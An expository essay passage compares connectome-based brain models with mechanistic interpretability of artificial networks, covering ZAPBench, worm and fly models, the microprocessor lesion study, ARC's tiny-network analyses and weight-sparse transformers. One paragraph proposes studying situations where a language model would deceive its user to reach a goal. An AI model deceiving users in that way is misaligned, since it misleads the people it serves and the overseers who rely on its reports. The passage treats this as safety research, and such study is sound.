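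ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025, uses such recordings to compare forecasting methods. It contains the activity of 71,721 neurons in one fish over 7,879 time steps, or about two hours. Each method predicts the next 32 steps, roughly half a minute, from a short stretch of activity.

The best method for forecasting neural activity depends on how much past activity the methods are given. *POCO* (2025) describes a network that combines each neuron's recent activity with a summary of the whole population's activity. Given four time steps, it beat the other methods that use each neuron's activity and roughly equalled a network that works from the raw video and needs much more computation. Given 256 steps, it did worse than the video network. Part of the difference may be due to information in the video that is lost when software reduces each neuron to a single number at each step.

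These programs forecast the fish's activity without modelling its synapses, so a good score on ZAPBench is evidence that the activity is predictable but does not show how the circuit produces it. The benchmark also uses only one fish, so it cannot show whether a method would work on another.

Its designers meant it to do more. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first benchmarks of this kind as tests that give a model both past activity and the connectome. Researchers were still correcting the tracing of the first zebrafish connectomes in 2025. Once they finish a connectome from a fish whose activity they have also recorded, modellers can test whether its wiring improves the forecasts. That would be a version of Creamer's comparison with shuffled wiring, in a vertebrate with hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm.

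### Which tests the models have passed

| Animal | Model | Hardest test passed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Creamer, Leifer and Pillow | Responses to stimulating single neurons, in worms not used for fitting | Immobilised worms, no behaviour, linear neurons |
| Worm | Simeon and colleagues | Activity two-thirds of a second ahead | No long forecasts and no synapses |
| Worm | BAAIWorm | Moving towards food in a simulated body | 136 of 302 neurons |
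| Fly | Shiu and colleagues | Effects of activating chosen neurons, checked in living flies | A few behaviours, no learning, no nerve cord |
| Fly | Lappalainen and colleagues | Responses of visual neurons that were not used for training | One visual circuit |
| Fly | Eon Systems | Recognisable behaviour in a simulated body | Trained controllers and no comparison with random wiring |
| Zebrafish | Forecasting models on ZAPBench | Half a minute of future activity, with varying success | One fish, no connectome, no perturbation |

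No model of any of these animals has passed a perturbation test across the whole nervous system and then produced normal behaviour in a body. The worm is closest to having such a test, since Randi's data cover most pairs of neurons in its head. The fly models have the best record of predicting what an intervention will make an animal do.

### Did the worm have to come first?

Shiu and colleagues modelled the fly by setting the strength of each connection according to its number of synapses. This rule works poorly in the worm, where it gave an R² below zero, but in the fly it led them to the right neurons for feeding and grooming. Waiting for a successful worm model before starting on the fly would have delayed a useful model.

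The fly and worm models were tested very differently. Shiu and colleagues asked which fly neurons matter for a few behaviours, and largely checked yes-or-no answers. Randi and colleagues measured how strongly each worm neuron affects each other one, for 23,433 pairs. By the looser standard of the fly study, the worm's anatomical model also had some success, because the pairs it identified as strong did respond more. Nobody has tested the fly model the way the worm model was tested, which would involve about 19 billion pairs of neurons (139,255 × 139,254). The premise that a method which fails on the worm will fail elsewhere has therefore not been fairly tested.

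The fly may also be easier to model in some ways. Its neurons mostly spike, so a simple spiking model suits them better than it suits the worm's. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and that wiring seems to determine more of what they do than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part. If this is why one constant was enough, there is reason to expect the same method to do worse in a mouse, and the fly's success would be weak support for skipping straight to mammals.

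The worm experiments also support the part of the staged argument that concerns measurement. Randi and colleagues could discover signals that bypass the wiring because they could stimulate nearly every neuron in the head, identify each one by name and repeat the work in mutants. In a mouse, experimenters who saw an unexpected response could not easily tell whether it came through the synapses of a cell they had not recorded. Creamer's comparison with shuffled wiring depended on the same data.

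Nobody has yet derived from these animals the structure-to-function mapping that supporters of the staged approach want most. The simplest candidate rule, that connection strength is proportional to synapse number, gives uneven results between the worm and the fly, and even between the fly's feeding circuit and its visual system. A better rule might include receptors and other molecules, but the current connectomes contain little information about these. None of the projects described here has improved a detailed model of a mammalian circuit, so the claim that their lessons will carry over to larger brains is still a prediction.

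Methods seem to be carrying over from one animal to another sooner than rules. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) argue in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the fly's connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. They propose estimating these effects with a linear model much like the one used for the worm. Pillow is an author of both the worm and fly studies. Leifer hopes the worm experiments will serve as a blueprint for combining the fly's connectome with fast recordings of its brain.

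## How the dispute carries over to artificial neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what an artificial neural network computes from its weights and internal activity, have a version of the same dispute. Some trace single units and connections, others start from a concept or a behaviour, and they disagree about whether to understand small networks before large ones. But much of the dispute about brains comes from limits on what experimenters can measure, and anyone with an artificial network's files can measure all of its weights and activity.

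### Working up from weights and down from behaviour

Suppose an artificial network receives two numbers, a and b, and has two units. Each unit passes on its total input if that is positive, and otherwise passes on zero:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂

A researcher working from the bottom up would read the weights and find that h₁ is active only when a is larger, that h₂ is active only when b is larger, and that the active unit's value is the distance between a and b. The network therefore outputs this distance, which is 3 for inputs of 5 and 2. A researcher working from the top down would try many pairs of numbers, notice that the output is always the distance between them, and then look inside the network for activity that tracks something the task needs, such as which number is larger.

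*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He and colleagues, 2024) applies the same labels to research on large networks. It classes work on circuits, which traces how small groups of units and connections produce a result, as bottom-up, and representation engineering as top-down. In representation engineering, researchers choose a concept such as honesty, record the network's activity on honest and dishonest text, and find the pattern that differs. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern to see whether the network's behaviour changes. The paper also sorts the tools for studying brains and artificial networks by Marr's three levels, and argues that both need different tools at each level.

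The terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" have shifted in meaning, though. Bottom-up brain modellers build something new, as the Blue Brain Project did, whereas bottom-up interpretability researchers take apart and describe a network that already runs. Top-down brain modellers propose a mechanism, while representation engineers may stop at finding a pattern of activity. For example, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, have found patterns for anger, joy and other emotions that they can turn up or down. It is possible to do this without knowing which weights produce the patterns.

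The basic parts of an artificial network are also less obvious than those of a brain model, because many units respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect that the meaningful variables, usually called features, will generally be neither units nor weights. Researchers have to discover them, as physicists had to discover subatomic particles.

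Other notions from brain modelling carry over more directly. An artificial network comes with a complete connectome that includes the sign and strength of every connection, information that worm modellers have lacked since the worm's wiring diagram was published in 1986. Researchers do not have to calibrate the network's parameters, because those parameters define it. They can run a perturbation test by silencing a unit. Degeneracy takes a different form, since researchers know the network's exact weights but may find several explanations that fit its behaviour.

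### The staged argument for artificial networks

Supporters of the staged approach to brains rely on premises about measurement, perturbation, failure and the transfer of lessons. The table shows how well each premise holds for artificial networks.

| Premise about | Brain | Artificial network | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nearly complete only in small animals, if at all | Complete at any size | No reason to start small |
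| Perturbation | Every neuron only in small animals | Any unit or weight, exactly | Testing single changes is easy at any size, but testing all combinations is possible only in small networks |
| Failure | Missing data may be to blame | No data are missing | A failure on a small network counts more heavily against a method |
| Carrying over | The rule from structure to function is unknown | The equation for each unit is known | Small networks can teach methods, but nobody needs them to learn how a unit works |

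*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, lists the practical advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images without noise, and the units do not change between studies. People at different institutions can study the same network, so Olah's colleagues know that unit 4c:447 in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 detects cars. Such networks also reuse the same weights at every position in an image, so they have far fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 for the early stages of vision in InceptionV1, against about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. These advantages require access to the weights, which companies keep private for many of the leading language models.

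The premise about perturbation still holds, but in a weaker form. The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with its number of units. An artificial network with 302 units, as many as the worm has neurons, has 2³⁰² possible combinations of units to silence, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network with 20 units has about a million, which a computer could test.

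Some useful shortcuts come from work on tiny networks. One group used a network with one hidden unit to show that silencing parts one at a time can mislead. According to The Transmitter, the group has since applied its method of silencing combinations of parts to a model with 56 billion parameters. But shortcuts can also link a behaviour to the wrong part of a network. In some experiments, changing weights outside the part that researchers had linked to a behaviour altered that behaviour as effectively as changing weights inside the part.

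The premise that failure on a small system counts against a method is stronger for artificial networks than for brains. As the worm calculation showed, a failure is much stronger evidence when the data are good. Interpretability researchers always have good data, so they cannot blame missing measurements when a method fails on a small network. The method may still fail because they lack time or skill, or because the small network is unusual, as the worm may be.

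At a neuroscience conference in 2026, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot figure them out, they probably cannot figure out brains either, according to an attendee's account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Artificial networks here play the role that the worm plays in the staged approach. The attendee agreed with the reasoning but thought it missed the point of the conference, since many neuroscientists are interested in animals rather than in intelligent systems generally. A more serious worry is that something about brains might make them easier to understand, such as clearer modules.

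### A perfect copy that explains nothing

Copying an artificial network's files produces a perfect emulation of it. The copy has the same weights, goes through the same internal steps and responds in the same way to any input or perturbation, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. It would pass all five tests of a circuit model, even if the person who copied it has no idea how it works.

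Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and other programmers can understand that code. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

Lillicrap and Kording think that people can understand only what they can describe compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long written books of advice. Researchers also could not readily shrink networks trained to recognise everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the shrunken versions.

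Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the complexity of the world. A person knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and such facts cannot be deduced from general principles. A system that handles thousands of kinds of object has to store a great many of them. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each neuron may be unique and carry traces of an animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn, since the learning rules may be short even if a description of what they produce is not.

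Validating a model and explaining a system may be different goals, so that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A complete emulation of a worm would be a great achievement, but biologists might understand it no better than they understand the worm. It would still help, because they could do experiments on it that they cannot do on the animal, as Blue Brain's researchers did when they cut the connections from layer 4 in their simulation. Interpretability researchers can already do such experiments on artificial neural networks, but they still find large networks hard to explain.

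*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already raised the same puzzle, along with the practical question of what smallest set of measurements would lead to the same understanding. Its example is a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six independent patterns. A description of those six patterns and how they change is much shorter than a list of what every unit does.

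Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording about understanding trained networks. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks use to handle new data, and concede that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if this is false. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites some evidence that fits their view. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at that point, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule.

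Grokking is best known from small networks trained on simple problems such as arithmetic, though, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that simple domains allow simple models. The two sides disagree most about systems that need many facts about the world. Even if a full description of such a network would be enormous, a short rule may describe part of what it does.

Explanations also need validation, because an explanation can match a network's outputs without describing how the network works. Someone could explain the two-unit network by the rule "double the amount by which a exceeds b, then subtract a and add b". For 5 and 2 this gives 6 − 5 + 2 = 3, and it gives the correct distance for every other pair. But the network does not compute the distance this way. If a researcher silences h₁, the network's output for 5 and 2 falls to 0, while the rule without its first step gives −3. Ayonrinde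 and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's. This distinction is much the same as the one between a simulation and an emulation.

An even harder test is to replace part of the network with a version built from the explanation. Olah describes a group that wrote a large part of an image-recognition network from scratch and spliced it into the original, which nobody can yet do with a patch of cortex.

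### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's methods to the MOS 6502, the chip mentioned earlier, to find out whether those methods lead to explanations. They used a simulation that engineers had built by photographing the chip under a microscope and tracing the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

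The researchers knew that a good answer would describe how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers that hold numbers and the circuit that adds them. It would also explain that the adder consists of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

In their version of a lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game drew its first picture.

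| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) A neuroscientist who found the 186 transistors might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". That would be badly wrong, because each one does a small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need at startup and the others do not.

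The other methods produced results that looked just as much like neuroscience:

- An algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as neurons in visual cortex respond to features of an image. None of the five examples shown had any direct role in setting brightness.
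- Average activity in different regions had rhythms like those of a brain, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. It missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that reduces all the activity to a few patterns picked out the chip's clock, and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

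Some of these findings are true, but none would lead anyone to the sequence of fetching, decoding and adding. Jonas and Kording suggest simpler tasks would have helped. If the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation, disabling transistors could have shown which ones that operation needs. They also say the most obvious help would have been a better theory, since researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. This favours top-down work, although bottom-up work produced the simulation.

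Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called comparing a chip to a brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A chip runs any program on fixed hardware, while a brain's connections change as it learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip. In Communications of the ACM, Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University objected that one group's failure does not mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories.

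Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that damage to a brain usually alters behaviour slightly, while damage to a chip tends to crash it. When researchers destroyed neurons in an area of the zebrafish brain that they thought important for swimming, the fish swam more often. Benster thinks stimulating the chip would work better than damaging it. An experimenter could vary the input to one transistor, then to a few that form a logic gate, and then to an adder, and combine the results with the wiring diagram. But this requires knowing where one module ends and the next begins, which nobody knows for a brain.

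Jonas and Kording accept that results from a chip may not generalise to brains, but argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, free of noise and open to any experiment. This seems right for the methods they tried, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

### Networks built to contain a known algorithm

Artificial networks avoid some of Sejnowski's objections. They are shaped by training, their weights both store information and determine how it is processed, and many have redundant parts. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore proposes using them to check the methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. However, nobody has a correct explanation of an ordinary trained network to check the results against, as engineers do for the chip.

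Researchers can test interpretability methods on a network that they have built to run a known algorithm. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of artificial network behind most language models. One such program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the sequence x, a, x, c, one part of the network marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. Another part averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. If an interpretability method locates the averaging in a different part of the network, the method is wrong.

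Networks made this way look unnatural because most of their weights are zero and each part has a single job. InterpBench, published by another group in 2024, uses training to make them more realistic. The training procedure replaces one part's activity on one input with its activity on another, and rewards the network if the output changes as it should under the algorithm. It also penalises the network if parts that should play no role affect the output. The resulting networks have more ordinary weights but still follow a known algorithm.

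Researchers can then score a method. If the algorithm uses 10 of a network's 100 connections and a method picks out 12, including 8 of those 10, it has missed 2 and wrongly included 4. Like the chip, this test is good for rejecting methods. A good score is less conclusive, because people chose the algorithms in these networks, and ordinary training may produce algorithms that no person would think of writing.

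### Reducing a detailed model to a simple one

Some neuroscientists have tried to reach an explanation by simplifying a detailed model step by step. Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, studied large output cells in the rat's touch cortex. They used multi-compartment model neurons inside an anatomically realistic network, because experimenters cannot yet record all the inputs to a neuron in a living animal. They considered only one situation, in which something touches a whisker of an anaesthetised rat.

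The researchers did not begin with a hypothesis about what the cell computes. They grouped its inputs by when they arrived, how far they were from the cell body and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, and fitted a weight for each group. The result has roughly this form:

chance of a spike = f(Σ s(d) × t(a) − r)

Each input adds s(d) × t(a), where d is its distance from the cell body and a is the time since it arrived. Excitatory and inhibitory inputs have separate weights. The penalty r applies if the cell has just fired, and f turns the total into a probability. This short formula predicted the detailed model's spikes with 97 per cent accuracy. It had the same form for seven model neurons with very different shapes and ion channels, although the weights varied somewhat.

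Most of the biological detail turned out not to matter for this question, but the researchers needed the detailed model to find that out. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* describes simulation software for similar work on the same type of cell. One use of the software is to explain why these cells respond to several whiskers, and why they respond about as quickly as cells in layer 4, the main entry point for touch signals. Experiments in living animals had given conflicting answers.

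A neuroscientist who worked on the reduction has proposed trying the approach on language models, but is not sure it will transfer. Researchers would choose a situation that matters for safety, such as one in which deceiving the user would help the model reach a goal, and look for the fewest input features that predict what the model does there. This would avoid much of Lillicrap and Kording's objection, because behaviour in one situation may have a short description even if the whole network does not. It would also be easier to check than the cortical version, because researchers could compare the formula with the language model itself, whereas the formula for the rat's cells is only as good as the detailed model it was derived from.

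This narrowness is also the main risk. Even for the rat's cells, the formula needs extra features when the animal moves its whiskers actively. The Transmitter describes simplified accounts of artificial networks that matched the training data well but failed on new kinds of input. A formula fitted to known cases of deception could likewise fail on an unfamiliar one. And because the method looks for input features that predict the output, it could simulate the behaviour well without finding the mechanism. To check for this, researchers would have to change the network's internal activity and see whether the formula still held.

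## Small networks first or large ones: results from interpretability

An interpretability researcher can try to explain a small network completely or a large one partly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, thinks researchers have put too little effort into the small ones. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC argues that explaining a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain a language model with billions.

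They add that language models can easily do the tasks these small networks learned, so explaining the small networks is practically a prerequisite for explaining the large ones. This second argument is weaker, because a language model may do the same task in a different way. Their first argument is the staged one from brain modelling, and it is stronger for small networks than for brains because researchers don't lack data on a network with 432 parameters.

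### Modular addition

Researchers had explained small trained networks before. The best-known case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 is 3. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add on a clock with 113 positions.

The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, or 3 o'clock. The network stores the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

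cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network in effect adds by turning the hands of several clocks, each at a different speed, and the answer is the number on which all the clocks agree. The network still added correctly after Nanda and colleagues removed the activity that did not fit this account, but it failed when they removed the activity that did.

Other researchers have explained how networks match brackets or carry out related algebraic operations. These tasks have a neat mathematical structure, which may have made the networks easier to explain.

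### A network with 10 parameters

One family of ARC's networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a set of hidden units after each:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = max(0, A hₜ + B xₜ)

scores = C hₙ

Here xₜ is the number that arrives at step t, h lists the activity of the hidden units, n is how many numbers the network reads, and A, B and C are tables of weights. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. With d hidden units, A has d × d weights, B has d and C has n × d. A network with two hidden units that reads two numbers therefore has 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 parameters.

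The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's researchers found weights that always pick it out. With those weights, the hidden units end up as:

first unit = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

second unit = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

The network uses the same two units as in the distance example in the previous section, but subtracts one from the other instead of adding them. For the list 5, 2, the units end at 0 and 3. The scores are 0 − 3 = −3 for the first position and 3 − 0 = 3 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 2.

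The trained network is almost the same, with slightly wrong weights. ARC's researchers proved that the difference between its two scores always has the form:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both a₀ and a₁ are positive, but their values depend on the list. A graph with x₀ across and x₁ up has six wedge-shaped regions, each with its own pair of values. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to be sure that the network is right. The other two lie along the line x₀ = x₁, where the network is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

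The network therefore makes mistakes only when one number is larger than the other by less than one part in 2,048. On the graph, these lists fill two thin slivers next to the line x₀ = x₁, one on each side of the origin. Each sliver has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians, so together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian. The test numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The error rate is therefore the slivers' share of a full circle, which is 2π radians:

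(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Learning as much by running the network on random lists would have taken tens of thousands of lists.

### Forty bits of surprise

ARC's researchers also want to know whether an explanation is complete, and for this they count bits of surprise. A fact that had one chance in two of being true adds one bit, and a fact that had one chance in 2,048 adds 11. Their explanation relies on these facts:

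- the signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions (4 bits)
- the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two regions (11 bits each, or 22)

The total is 40 bits, which is as surprising as predicting 40 coin tosses correctly in a row. ARC's researchers compare this with the amount of selection in training. If training was equivalent to picking the best of about a trillion random networks (2⁴⁰), it also supplied 40 bits, which accounts for all of the surprise. If an explanation needed many more bits than training supplied, it would leave as coincidence something that has a simpler cause.

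They think the two figures plausibly match, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. Nobody measured the selection directly, so "complete" is a reasonable judgement.

### From 32 parameters to 432

| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
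| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

Checking every region one by one soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between its units. They also used what they learned to build a better version by hand that was 99.99 per cent accurate.

For the 432-parameter network they tried to work out what each unit keeps track of. Two of the units, which can be called u and v, form a small circuit that is nearly separate from the rest. After each number x, they change at the same time:

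new u = max(0, u + v)

new v = max(0, x − u − v)

Both u and v start at zero. For the list 3, 9, 7, the pair (u, v) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 6), then (9, 0). The sum u + v is always the largest number so far, as long as at least one number has been positive.

Another unit tracks how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. Two more do the same but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. This helps find the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, the maximum is 9 without the 3 or the 7, but 7 without the 9. ARC's researchers built a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that calculates all ten of these maximums for a list of ten numbers. It was 99 per cent accurate.

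That left 11 of the trained network's 16 units, most of them more densely connected. The researchers could not match most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. As with Spaun, a design that does the task well may not be the one the real system uses.

### Estimating accuracy without sampling

ARC's researchers wanted to test explanations in a way that did not depend on whether they felt satisfying. Researchers usually estimate a network's accuracy by sampling, or running it on random inputs and counting the right answers. With 10,000 random lists, an estimate for the 432-parameter network would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.953 × 0.047 ÷ 10,000). Reducing that error tenfold takes 100 times as many lists.

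ARC's challenge is to estimate a network's accuracy from its structure, as closely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions.

The motive for trying to beat sampling is safety. Sampling relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million tests will almost certainly miss it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* also explains that beating sampling is a more concrete goal than the group's earlier ones and closer to useful applications.

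The test is hard to pass on tiny networks, because sampling them takes almost no compute. A person could understand roughly how the 432-parameter network works and still fail to beat sampling. A method could also pass without anyone understanding the network, since ARC wants an algorithm to do the analysis. ARC's researchers accept that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for their approach. Their difficulties are therefore weaker evidence that people can't understand small networks than they first seem.

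### Progress since January 2026

Two readers soon replied to ARC's post with partial explanations of the 432-parameter network. One showed that a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in four of the units. The other, Martin Keane, sorted the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". Someone asked whether Keane's analysis could be used to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights. Keane replied that the network could be simplified by working out which units are active after each step, so that the remaining steps become linear arithmetic. Keane then posted more analysis but was not sure that it was what had been asked for.

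In his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (31 August 2026), Jacob Hilton, one of the ARC researchers who work on these networks, still described the target as surprisingly difficult to reach.

ARC has done better with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Their method calculates how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. For example, if the input to a unit follows a standard bell curve and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be calculated without running the unit. In a wide network, each unit sums so many inputs that the total stays close to a bell curve, and the method tracks the small departures from it.

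ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, mechanistic estimation sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same error. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as a million samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30 per cent, whereas the samples would probably not have included a single example of the event.

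The programs are often slower than sampling in practice, because the researchers made no serious attempt to speed them up. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a contest to improve on the method, open to any approach, including sampling. The networks in the first phase were 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

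The method's main limitation is that it relies on the weights being random, while training gives them structure. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a method using a network's weights and training history can match any other way of estimating the network's behaviour. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. But a researcher at ARC writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

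### Training a language model to be simple

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make larger networks as easy to understand as small ones by changing how they train them. In an ordinary language model, each unit connects to thousands of others, and most units seem to do several unrelated jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about one in 1,000 was nonzero.

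They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuit had to give the right answer a probability of roughly 86 per cent. At any given level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary dense models that predict text equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

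The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, a part that can look back at earlier text uses the first unit to find the quotation mark and copies its type from the second.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. For example, a list inside another list might have two opening brackets among 10 symbols, an average of 0.2, while a simple list of the same length has one, an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 symbols, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists and found that the full model made this mistake, as did ordinary dense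 models of similar ability.

This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers predicted a failure that they had not used to find the circuit. But the bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task beforehand.

Making a model sparser makes it easier to explain but worse at predicting text. A larger model can improve on both, though Gao and colleagues could not keep their models easy to explain beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so they think it infeasible to train a leading model this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists both the limit on size and the amount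 of computation as problems.

As an alternative, the researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close with the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. Other researchers have since worked on extracting sparse circuits directly from dense models, as in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

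### Clear circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with smaller models trained on simple stories. Drori reports that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked easy to understand, but some of these circuits did not show what the model was doing.

In one test, the search had to find a circuit for a nonsense task, completing a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". The model had no reason to have this ability, but the search assembled it from only about 30 parts, with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 10 parts.

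Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In every sentence Drori used to search for circuits, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by checking the first name, which is the right method, or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model chose correctly 81 per cent of the time when both people were the same sex, so it could not have been relying on the second name. But when Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, it often found only circuits that used the wrong method.

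Brain modellers would recognise this as degeneracy, and as a reason to keep some data back for validation. Drori set the frozen parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. The results count against the method of searching for circuits, but are weak evidence about sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives separate support for the training, reporting that people can make sense of more of the individual weights in sparse models than in dense ones.

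### Partial explanations of deployed models

The main argument for starting with large networks is that people use them, so even a partial explanation can matter now. In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how one of its Claude models arrives at a particular answer. The researchers first trained a replacement for part of the model, in which each unit is meant to represent one recognisable feature, such as "Texas". For a given question, they then graphed the active features and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer.

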